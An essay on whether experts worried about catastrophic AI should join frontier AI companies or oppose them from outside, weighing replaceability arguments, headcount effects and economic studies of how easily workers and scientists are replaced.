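# Working with or against the builders of dangerous technologies: replacement, influence and the record of high-hazard engineering

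## The choice and the two arguments

Experts who think a technology could kill many people can join an organisation that develops it and try to make it safer, or stay outside and try to slow, restrict or stop it. Nuclear physicists and reactor engineers faced this choice in the twentieth century, and AI researchers face it now.

A software engineer who believes that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe might receive an offer to join the safety team at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The engineer would test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and find ways to make them less harmful. Few outsiders have comparable access. But the tests would also help the company bring its models to market, and a salary paid partly in shares would give the engineer a financial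 stake in the company's success.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2025) accepted such an offer despite his fears about the technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that it destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that Anthropic itself might well play an important part in the disaster. He joined the company to help design the character and rules of conduct of Claude, its AI model, but wrote that he was not sure he had made the right decision.

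In this report, a builder is any organisation that develops a dangerous technology, such as a weapons laboratory, a reactor vendor or an AI company. An insider is a safety-minded expert on a builder's staff. An opponent is someone outside the builders who tries to slow, restrict or stop the technology by lawful means.

Safety work aims to make a system less dangerous and capabilities work aims to make it more powerful, but one project can do both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the method makes models easier to control but has arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want attracts more buyers and investment. The guide also says that the overwhelming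 majority of jobs at frontier AI companies, in sales and fundraising as well as in research, hasten the arrival of more powerful systems, but the engineer has been offered one of the exceptions.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the engineer finds a flaw that a colleague would have found a month later, the engineer's counterfactual impact is that the flaw gets fixed a month sooner. This matters a great deal if the company was about to release the model, but hardly at all if release was a year away. Likewise, an opponent who campaigns successfully for a law has no counterfactual impact if the legislature would have passed it anyway.

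### Positions between the poles

The engineer has more than two options. They could work for an independent evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who had just accepted a post on a frontier company's safety team, counts this independence as an advantage, because an outside evaluator can argue openly that a company's past release was dangerous. Governments also employ technical staff, at places such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike an evaluator, a regulator's official can use legal power over the builder, as a nuclear plant inspector does.

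A critic with access may study the company's models, read its draft plans and talk to its staff while being paid by someone else. Companies also adopt ideas from these critics. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its users, and the companies later adopted it. According to the newly hired researcher, most of the promising lines of safety research began outside the frontier companies.

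An insider can also dissent in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and stayed in his job (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

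The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for such decisions in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Economists of his day favoured exit. Hirschman quoted Milton Friedman, who wanted parents to be able to move their children to another school without going through "cumbrous political channels". But Hirschman had seen exit fail in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad partly because the customers with most reason to complain had switched to lorries. Exit can thus deprive an organisation of its best critics, although the threat of it also makes managers listen to them. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives voice time to work, but it can also keep people in place long after voice has failed. Hirschman also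 saw that someone who leaves an organisation that endangers the public still lives with the danger, unlike a customer who gives up a bad product.

Hirschman wrote mostly about people who already belonged to a firm, party or state, but an engineer with a job offer has not yet joined. Declining the offer resembles exit, but the company learns little from a quiet refusal, and someone who has never worked there cannot threaten to resign.

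### The case for joining, premise by premise

Advocates of joining seldom write their argument out in full. It has six premises about how the world works.

1. Someone will build the technology anyway. In its stronger form, the race premise, the claim is that this someone would also be less careful. Carlsmith gives it great weight: in his view the only viable justifications for trying to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, appeal to the possibility that somebody else will develop it instead.

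2. If I refuse, a less careful person takes the post. This premise concerns one desk in one building, and it can be false even if the first is true. The replacement, the person who would hold the job if the first candidate declined it, might be just as careful, or the company might hire both. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports far more applicants for safety teams than places, and leaves open how much worse the next-best hire would be. What a refusal changes depends on a calculation about hiring, which the slogan "someone else will do it" skips.

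3. Insiders can change what the organisation builds. The newly hired researcher explains the advantage as a matter of distance. For an outsider's safety method to matter, the company's staff must read about it, think it good enough to alter their own plans, and then put it to use. An insider has a manager whose job includes making the case for the team's work to the people who decide. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the outsider's longer route may also take too long.

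4. The organisation will listen when it matters. An insider may improve a hundred small things and still lose the argument on the day of a dangerous release. Much depends here on whether the insider has authority to stop, the formal power to halt a design, test, launch or release, or only the chance to advise against it.

5. The side effects of joining are smaller than the good it does. The insider's work may speed up the technology. It may add to the organisation's lent credibility, the trust that a builder gains because respected safety experts work for it. Colleagues and pay may also change the insider's own judgement, which is the hardest cost to notice from the inside.

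6. Opposition from outside would achieve less. The comparison is between two uses of the same person's working life. A gifted engineer who writes poorly and dislikes politics might do more good in a company even if campaigning is, in general, the more effective course. For someone with the opposite gifts the answer could be reversed.

Even if all six are true, the conclusion does not follow without a moral premise, that taking part is permissible. Many people think that some acts are wrong even when refusing to do them would not improve the result. 80,000 Hours appeals to this view when it says that common sense weighs strongly against doing harmful work oneself, even if the work would go ahead regardless. The newly hired researcher also finds it reasonable to feel bad about working for an organisation that builds such a technology, even in a role that promotes safety. Carlsmith asks first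 whether a job at a harmful institution could have good effects, and then, as a separate question, whether taking it would be right. His intuition is that for some people he knows, the answer to both is yes.

The argument does not assume that the builder does more good than harm. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but says his decision does not depend on this, because one person's work can push against an employer's general direction. An engineer on the safety team can use that reasoning, but it is much less useful to someone who sells the product or makes the models more powerful. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid such roles unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the company as a whole to succeed.

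### The alliance of 2022

An essay by the writer Scott Alexander, published in 2022 a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was an early statement of the choice in AI. Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental campaigners saw themselves as one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace would work on fossil fuel safety, and everyone would go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Two of the largest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies.

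He thought the people in those companies were probably comparing AI to aviation, where building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing are complementary jobs and nobody expects an expert on crashes to campaign against flight. The comparison fits AI if engineers can learn to make powerful systems safe while they build them. Many people in AI safety believed instead that nobody yet knew how to do this, that the first failure might leave no chance to try again, and that delay was the best hope. On that view, the environmental campaigners had the better model. Alexander said that following it would mean disapproving of friends who went into capabilities research and agitating for rules heavy enough to hold the industry back. He ruled out anything violent or illegal. His examples of regulation that had effectively stopped an industry included the American restrictions on nuclear power.

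Alexander then explained why so few people took that course. People worried about AI safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies easiest to shame were also the ones that took the danger most seriously. If they slowed down, firms that cared less would take the lead. He illustrated the choice with invented dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He conceded that the true gap might be thirty years, and that this might be long enough to make AI safe.

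Ending the alliance would also have had drawbacks. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them the newest models to study, and they might withdraw both the funding and the access. New safety researchers came from the wider AI field, where researchers generally liked their field and might come to see its critics the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also willing to discuss stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might help to draft regulation. Alexander found the case for a break "pretty slim" when weighed against these drawbacks.

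The essay describes a smaller field than today's. It names OpenAI as the maker of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and Facebook and Salesforce as the next firms after it. An expert who turned down a company in 2022 had few other places to work. By 2024, when 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its guide, it could list many jobs in government institutes, think tanks and nonprofits. Opposition has also gained support from elected politicians. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*).

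### The case against joining

Joe Rogero answered the engineer's question in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, a June 2025 essay. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should take such a job, and he always said no. He argues that the companies chiefly produce research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines closer. Since none of the companies is on course to make such machines safe, he reasons, contributing to that research brings extinction closer. He calls refusing these jobs a very strong default, then examines the reasons people give for making an exception.

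Some applicants say they will do safety work but refuse to work on capabilities. Rogero does not expect the company to force them. He objects that most safety work at these companies makes further scaling possible, or provides an excuse for it, and does not address the hard problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots marketable. Even a test for dangerous abilities can become a target that developers train towards.

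He grants that the companies have produced landmark research, including much of the world's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He would like to see more of it. But the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful and will use safety findings for that purpose wherever they can. He does not expect one extra researcher to improve the odds much. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the researcher from taking a valuable result elsewhere.

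Another argument for joining is that someone must be inside to raise the alarm. Rogero has some sympathy with this argument but sees three obstacles. Companies will keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and a newcomer is unlikely to rise above the worried people who already hold those positions. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because even if the law prevents dismissal, the company can move the person away from sensitive work. There may also never be an unmistakable moment to raise the alarm. Evidence that seems damning to an expert may not persuade a politician, so the insider may wait too long for something clearer.

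He is harsher on the hope of steering a company from within. To succeed, an insider would have to gain influence in an organisation already committed to speed, keep thinking independently, push against the company's financial interest and survive the backlash. Many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff had left by the time he wrote, and he concludes that people have already tried this and "the incentives won". He also does not accept that engineers need the job for the experience, arguing that anyone good enough to be hired is probably good enough to do valuable research elsewhere.

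The remaining argument is "better me than the alternative". Rogero says it rests on three assumptions: that the newcomer would advance capabilities no faster than the next candidate, that the newcomer would make a real difference to safety, and that policy work is hopeless. He says the first may be true, but he would not want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He doubts the second for the reasons already given. He calls the third an unforced error, since many policymakers privately admit they are seriously worried, most Americans support regulation, and a crisis can change politics quickly. He recommends that the engineer go into policy and technical governance, or join an independent group such as METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research.

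Carlsmith decided to join, but he disagrees with Rogero less than one might expect. He too believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he supports a global halt until somebody does. But he does not want safety-minded people to work only on restraint, because a pause gives time for research into making AI safe, which someone has to do. He also questions whether restraint is always best pursued from outside. He thinks companies like Anthropic are unusually well placed to do some kinds of good, such as publishing credible evidence that their own models are dangerous and lobbying for rules that bind their competitors. However, he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things when the cost to its business would be high.

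## Replacement: what changes when one person declines a post

Suppose a surgeon saves 100 lives. If the surgeon had chosen another profession, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who we can assume would have saved 90 of the same patients. The first surgeon's counterfactual impact is then ten lives. *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, expresses this as a fraction of the visible impact, here 10%. The fraction would be zero for a worker with a perfect substitute and 100% for one nobody could replace.

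People who defend taking a job at a dangerous company also subtract the harm a replacement would have done. They argue that the person who accepts the job adds almost no harm if the next candidate would have done nearly as much.

### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher MacAskill (2013) set out the argument in detail in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. His example is Sophie, a graduate who can work as a charity doctor in the developing world or take a lucrative job and donate two thirds of her pay. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and her slightly less efficient replacement would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week. The next holder of the lucrative job would probably donate very little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not happen without her. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating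 as by working for a charity. Only a factor of two in that figure comes from replacement, because he assumes that half the benefit of the charity work would have happened anyway. The rest comes from paying two charity workers instead of being one, and from choosing a charity ten times as cost-effective.

MacAskill then turns to harmful jobs. Suppose the best-paid work open to Sophie is engineering for a petrochemical company. The company has other applicants, so her refusal would barely change its carbon emissions. If she accepts, she will probably cause no more emissions than whoever would take the job instead, and perhaps fewer, because she cares about the damage and he assumes the typical petroleum engineer does not. Her donations make some people better off, and nobody is worse off. He excludes jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He separately answers the objections that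 it is wrong to do harm even if someone else would otherwise have done it, and that it is wrong to betray one's own convictions.

This is premise 2 in a pure form, because the job is competitive, a replacement is certain, and the newcomer cares more than the replacement does. In a footnote, MacAskill grants that replacement can be "considerably more complex" in practice, but says this does not affect the basic philosophical point. That complexity does affect whether a particular engineer should accept an offer.

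### Where the replacement comes from

Whoever takes a refused job usually leaves or turns down another one. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a master's thesis he wrote in the year 80,000 Hours began, called the surgeon's subtraction the Simple Analysis. He criticised it for overlooking what he called the Iteration Effect: the replacement's old job falls vacant, someone else fills it, that person's job falls vacant in turn, and so on. His Sophisticated Analysis counts the effect of every step. For a single step, the calculation is:

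Change in value = [you in the post − your replacement in the post] + [your replacement's other job − your other job]

Suppose the engineer would do safety work worth 10 units at the AI company, and the runner-up would do work worth 8 there. If the engineer accepts, the runner-up will go to an independent evaluator and do work worth 6. If the engineer declines, they will take a policy job and do work worth 7. Accepting therefore adds 2 units at the company and loses 1 elsewhere, for a net gain of 1. If the policy job were worth 9, accepting would instead produce a net loss of 1, and the engineer would do more good by declining, despite being the better candidate.

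Rearranging the same four terms gives a comparison of what each person gains by holding this post instead of their other job. The person who gains more has what economists call a comparative advantage. Christiano (2013), in rough notes on whether to work on an important project or pay others to do it, recommended a similar test, which compares the job seeker with the marginal person, the one who would join the project if it raised wages a little. He thought this easier than estimating impact from scratch, because every job seeker already has to judge how well they suit a line of work compared with other people in it.

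The marginal person may be much less able than the runner-up. Suppose there are three equally important safety posts and four candidates whose work would be worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 units. The employers hire the first three and get 27 units. If the best candidate goes elsewhere, the other three each move up a place and the total falls to 24. Each post loses one unit, so the field loses three, which is the gap between the best candidate and the fourth. Christiano suggests this comparison for big projects, using the worst person currently on the project as a reasonable approximation of the marginal one.

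The second bracket of the formula also gives a reason for hope, because someone who takes a competitive job releases the runner-up to do something else. Todd told Koehler in the 2020 episode that if the job would certainly have been filled anyway, taking it frees a whole extra person for other useful work. If nobody else would have filled it, the person who takes it is responsible for all of the visible good. Koehler objected that the released person needs somewhere useful to go. If a field has a hundred good posts and the newcomer takes the last one, the runner-up cannot contribute by working there. Todd agreed that the newcomer would then be more replaceable, though the runner-up could still take an ordinary job and donate. The objection has some force in AI safety if applicants greatly outnumber places.

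Even when the runner-up finds good work, the newcomer may not value that work. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a post that an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance the priorities of the people displaced. For example, an engineer who fears losing control of AI might displace a researcher who then studies biased hiring software. The result is more research on bias, while the work on control continues much as it would have anyway.

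### When the employer can hire both

All these calculations assume that the company has one position and will fill it. Many companies could instead hire both candidates or leave the position empty. The headcount effect measures this as the average number of extra people employed in a field when one more person becomes willing to work in it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) derives it from supply and demand.

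One more willing worker pushes the field's wage down by a tiny amount, and two groups react. Employers hire slightly more people because labour has become cheaper. Some workers decide that the field no longer pays enough and go elsewhere. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the wage falls by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks when the wage falls by 1%. (Economists give the demand figure a minus sign, because hiring and wages move in opposite directions. The formula below uses its size without the sign.)

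The two reactions together have to make room for exactly one newcomer. In a field of N workers where the wage falls by x per cent, employers create N × x/100 × demand elasticity new places, and N × x/100 × supply elasticity other workers leave. These two numbers add up to one. The share that comes from new places is therefore:

Headcount effect = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

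If the two elasticities are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. If workers leave more readily than employers create posts, the newcomer adds less than half. The same fraction appears in the blogger Kuhn's essay *Replaceability arguments are overblown*.

A labour market usually does not respond to one person, because no manager revises a budget when wages change by a fraction of a penny. But if a thousand extra workers would change the number of jobs, then one more worker must sometimes be enough to make an employer hire. On average, each worker has a thousandth of the effect of the whole thousand.

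Where the state or a profession fixes the number of places, as with British training posts for doctors and barristers, the headcount effect is about zero. A binding minimum wage can have the same result, because the wage cannot fall and employers have no reason to hire more. 80,000 Hours puts the effect below one half for banking and consultancy, because people in those jobs move easily to other industries, and between one half and one for charities, because people who want charity work tend to stay in it. The effect is highest, close to one, under what Kuhn calls threshold hiring. He says that the trading firm Jane Street has no quota and hires every qualified person it can find, so a recruit there does not take a job from anyone else.

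Few reliable estimates exist for particular occupations. The 80,000 Hours article cites one study that put the supply elasticity of nurses to an individual hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. For a hospital with a demand elasticity of 1, the headcount effect could therefore be from about 0.2 to 0.9. Economists are still working on the problem. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) models a labour market in which supply elasticities differ between occupations.

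Now suppose that a job at a dangerous company does net harm. The replacement would do 10 units of it. You are slightly better at the job, so you would do 11. The calculation is:

Harm you add = your harm − (1 − headcount effect) × replacement's harm

If the headcount effect is 0, you add one unit, as in the simple calculation. If the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 0.5, the headcount effect is 1/1.5, or two thirds. You then keep someone else out a third of the time, and you add 11 − 10/3, or about 7.7 units. Todd, commenting on Kuhn's essay, put the usual range of the headcount effect at 0.2 to 0.8.

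| Headcount effect | Harm you add if you would do 11 units | Most harm you could do without making things worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows how hard it is to justify taking a post with "better me than the alternative". If the headcount effect is two thirds, someone who joins in order to do the job less harmfully has to do two thirds less harm than the next candidate just to leave the total harm unchanged, so being a little more careful is not nearly enough.

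The example assumes that the person displaced is the runner-up for the same post, and it ignores what both people would do elsewhere. In a real market, the displaced person is whoever was closest to leaving the field or failing to get into it, and they may work for another firm on something quite different. If that person would have done only 4 units of harm, you add 9.7 units instead of 7.7. The formula also counts people rather than their output. As Todd pointed out to Koehler, Britain has around a hundred thousand doctors, so one more probably does much less good than the average doctor. But in a very small start-up, an extra person may make the others more productive by allowing everyone to specialise.

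The engineer with the offer from the safety team cannot work out the headcount effect from the number of applicants. A company with a fixed budget for ten researchers turns most people away, and so does a company that hires everyone above a very high threshold. In 2020 Todd thought AI safety research was closer to the second case, and said that anyone above the threshold could usually get a job. Even then, the headcount effect would be less than one. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, Christiano argued that a firm's threshold depends on how crowded its sector is, so it rises slowly as more people enter. He would expect even a firm committed to hiring by threshold to behave, over time, much as supply and demand predict.

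### The symmetry problem

Engineers who use the replacement argument are often tempted to discount their work that speeds up dangerous AI, because someone else would have done it, but give themselves full credit for work that makes AI safer. This is inconsistent, because by default the runner-up for the post would have done both.

Suppose the post involves 9 units of good and 12 of harm, and the runner-up has the same skills and values as the engineer. Leaving aside what the two would do elsewhere, the net effect of accepting the post is the headcount effect multiplied by 9 − 12. If the headcount effect is zero, nothing changes. If it is two thirds, the engineer adds 6 units of good and 8 of harm, for a net loss of 2. With identical candidates, a headcount effect between 0 and 1 can shrink the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. Premise 2 therefore requires the candidates to differ in values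 or skill.

The essay *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* assumes that the next-best candidate will probably have similar values and skills to the person who declines. This seems a fair guess for the safety team of an AI company, since people who do not worry about AI have less reason to apply. A less careful replacement seems more likely in ordinary engineering or sales, where most applicants may never have thought about catastrophe. But someone who writes product code to a specification has few chances to make a difference by being careful, so the difference in values may not affect the work.

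Commitment is most likely to make a difference in research that nobody can closely supervise. Christiano thought that people who care about a project work harder and more creatively, in ways an employer cannot monitor, and that the effect was quite large in practice. Todd argued that a researcher who badly wants to know what would make AI safe will choose more effective topics than one who merely finds the subject interesting, and that a company cannot quickly buy that motivation with higher pay. This is a good reason to think that a committed researcher is hard to replace on a safety team. It does not justify the same person's capabilities work, and it does not distinguish the researcher from the runner-up if most of the other applicants are equally committed.

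A more skilled engineer finds more flaws but also builds a more powerful product, which is why Rogero worried about being too good at the job.

The gap between the best two applicants for a post depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) reports a simple simulation with random pools of applicants. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as the pool grows and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so the runner-up is nearly as good. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, as with incomes or academic citations, the gap can widen as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. Hundreds of applications therefore do not prove that the first choice is replaceable.

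But when an employer hires ten people at once, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh candidates, which in the log-normal simulation was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The same applies to a company whose hiring outpaces the growth of its applicant pool. This is a problem for premise 2 in the case of a fast-growing AI company. The last person it hires is probably much like the first person it rejects, and it may soon hire that person too. The simulation also assumes that employers can tell who is best. When 80,000 Hours added errors of judgement to the model, the gaps shrank.

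Managers' estimates suggest larger differences. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On average, they valued getting their first choice rather than their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. Filling the post rather than leaving it empty was worth $272,222 and $1.45 million respectively. By these estimates, the first choice adds about a third of the value, and the runner-up would have provided the rest. The answers varied by a factor of a hundred or more, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. They were also guessing about candidates who mostly never did the job. Studies of what happened after experts left are better evidence.

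### Why 80,000 Hours retreated

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the argument and later to discredit it. In March 2012 it published *The replaceability effect*, which asked whether it is bad to become a banker if banking itself is bad. When Kuhn attacked the reasoning, Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had never told anyone that the direct effect of a harmful career is zero. But in July 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, he conceded that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

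Todd still accepted that counterfactual impact is smaller than visible impact, but he complained that nobody knew how much smaller. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the person displaced has an impact elsewhere. If counterfactual impact is half of visible impact, he wrote, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". A harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to follow.

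Todd described two opposite mistakes. Some readers had excused harmful jobs because someone else would do the damage anyway, while others had turned down jobs at promising nonprofits because someone else would do the good. The second mistake is an example of the symmetry problem, and Todd suspected that it had put people off working at 80,000 Hours itself. He apologised for this and for taking so long to correct the record. By 2020 he regarded replacement as a fairly small correction, perhaps 50%, to estimates that were uncertain by much more than that, and 80,000 Hours no longer gave it a prominent place in its career advice.

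The 2024 revision of the organisation's guide to frontier AI companies considers the argument and finds it weak. According to the guide, someone who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours also takes the companies' high salaries and rapid hiring as signs that they are short of talent, so an extra willing worker means more work done. This implies that the headcount effect for these companies is probably well above zero. The guide adds that replacement is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision. That difficulty is a reason to doubt confident claims on both sides, including the claim that a refusal would slow a company down by a whole person's work.

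### The best case for the argument

A defender of joining can argue that accepting a job sometimes changes who makes an important decision, rather than that it changes nothing. A company has one head of safety and perhaps a handful of release reviewers, and it will fill those posts whoever declines them. The headcount effect is then close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the first bracket of the formula. These posts also leave much to the holder's judgement, so a difference in values can affect what the company does. If the runner-up would have approved a dangerous release and the first choice would have persuaded the company to delay it, the difference between them is far more than one unit in ten.

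MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the proceeds to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Schindler differed enormously from his likely replacement, and he controlled the factories. A junior engineer usually has no such control, and one who openly worked that inefficiently would soon lose the job.

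Schindler also shows why MacAskill combines doing less harm than the replacement with giving money away. Donations are hard to replace, because the next employee would probably keep the money. An engineer who joined an AI company and gave half the salary to independent safety research would add something that the runner-up might not. But if the headcount effect is above zero, the donations have to outweigh a large part of the job's harm as well as the small difference between the two candidates. A post on the ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who said that, to undo the damage, the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give charity more than they had ever made.

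An engineer whose own work at the company does more good than harm hardly needs the replacement argument. The company gains useful work if it hires the engineer in addition to everyone else, and gains more if it hires the engineer in place of someone worse. The engineer still has to compare the job with other options. The argument matters most to people whose work would do net harm. For them, it works only if the number of posts is nearly fixed and the runner-up would do clearly more damage. In 2015 Todd suggested checking the first condition by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you. If the manager says that the post would stay empty, nobody else was going to do the work.

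## How replaceable experts have proved to be

Employers can only guess what they would do without a particular candidate, so economists have studied what happened after organisations lost people they wanted to keep. Resignations are poor evidence because people often leave firms that are already in trouble, and that trouble may also explain any later fall in output. Sudden deaths and political purges largely avoid this problem because their causes have little to do with how the work was going.

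### Deaths in small firms

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study 33,983 deaths from 1980 onwards among full-time workers at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. To exclude long illnesses, the economists left out anyone who had been in hospital or on extended sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education and similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year, and then compared the two firms.

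The firms replaced the people they had lost, but slowly. The average firm hired 0.40 more people than its counterpart in the first year after a death, 0.23 more in the second and 0.08 more in the third. Its staff was smaller by 0.34 of a worker after one year and by 0.12 after two, with no detectable difference after that. Together, the two shortfalls come to about half a year of one person's work. The recruits were older and more experienced than the people the firm would otherwise have hired, and in those respects resembled the worker who had died.

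Replacement was also expensive. Firms raised the pay of the remaining full-time staff by an average of €187 each in the first year, and those staff became slightly more likely to stay. Jäger and colleagues fitted a model of hiring and wages to these figures and estimated that replacing one worker costs between 65% and 278% of an annual salary. Estimates from employer surveys are typically about a month's pay. The cost was roughly twice as high where relatively few people in the local labour market shared the dead worker's occupation. Replacement may be expensive even where there are many applicants. Pay rose more, if anything, where unemployment was high, perhaps because employers had to search through a larger and less select pool.

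If many experts refused to work for a builder at once, it would have to recruit faster, and each extra hire might cost more than the last. The model allows for this, but the estimated effect is small. The cost of one more hire rises with the hiring rate to the power of 0.06, so doubling the rate raises the cost by about 4%. This estimate comes from firms that lost one person at a time and may not apply to an organised boycott.

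These results support the claim that someone else will take the job. They do not show the headcount effect, because a firm that recruits from a competitor leaves a vacancy there, and the study did not track whether those vacancies were filled. An employer also loses more when a worker dies than when a candidate declines an offer. The workers who died had been with their firms for about nine years on average and had knowledge that a newcomer would lack. The study is therefore a better guide to what a builder loses when an experienced employee resigns than when a candidate turns down a job.

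Most of the workers had roughly an apprentice's education. The economists lacked suitable productivity data, so they could not tell whether the recruits did the job as well. Skilled people seem to have been harder to replace. When a manager or a worker in a highly skilled occupation died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, which suggests that those colleagues were worth less to the firm without the person who had died. These deaths were less common, so the estimates are imprecise.

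### Deaths of star scientists

Evidence from science shows more directly how losing one expert affects other people's work. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) followed the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5 to 8% on average, and the decline lasted. They could find new co-authors, but apparently nobody fully replaced the star. If a star had 50 equally productive collaborators, their combined loss would equal the entire output of 2.5 to 4 of them. An estimate of the star's counterfactual impact that counted only the star's own papers would miss this loss.

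Azoulay and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the losses depended more on shared ideas than on physical or social closeness. This weakens one argument for joining an AI company, since a safety researcher at an independent institute might help the company's staff almost as much as one who sits beside them. But AI companies, unlike academics, keep much of their research secret, so the outside researcher may not know which problems the staff are working on.

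A field can also recover in a different form. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. The economists identified the narrow subfields in which each had worked, using an algorithm that compares the keywords, titles and abstracts of papers. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

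After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. These newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive, and most of the newcomers entered subfields whose star had been especially accomplished. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. There were signs, though, that surviving collaborators could still limit entry, particularly in tight-knit subfields or where they influenced funding and publication.

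For a specialist deciding whether to take a post, this means a replacement may do different work rather than 90% of the same work. A famous safety researcher who sets a company's research agenda might discourage others from trying rival approaches, so staying away might leave more room for those approaches. A promising but little-known candidate has no such effect. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to sciences such as particle physics, where research needs so much capital that a few large teams dominate. The same warning applies to frontier AI, where an outsider with a good idea may not have the computing power to try it on the most capable models.

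### The dismissals of 1933

Unlike a scientist who dies, a specialist who declines a post goes on to do something else. The Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities in 1933 is a closer comparison in this respect. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used the dismissals to test whether the scientists who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues. His data covered all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

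He found no evidence that they did. Even the loss of very good scientists had no detectable effect on the output of others in the same department. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, he reports that the quality of a professor's co-authors mattered a great deal, and that the quality of the local faculty mattered greatly to PhD students. He suggests students depended more on their departments because they did not yet have professional networks elsewhere.

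Waldinger's results fit those on star scientists. In both cases, established researchers depended on the people they shared problems with, who might work in another city. These results suggest that a safety specialist would not make a whole company more productive merely by being in the building. Training junior staff may have a larger effect, but a specialist could also do that at a university department or an independent institute.

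Many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persecution and Escape*, found that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to colleagues who had left in 1933 or 1934. Universities elsewhere therefore gained part of what German departments lost, and a study of the people who stayed behind does not count that gain.

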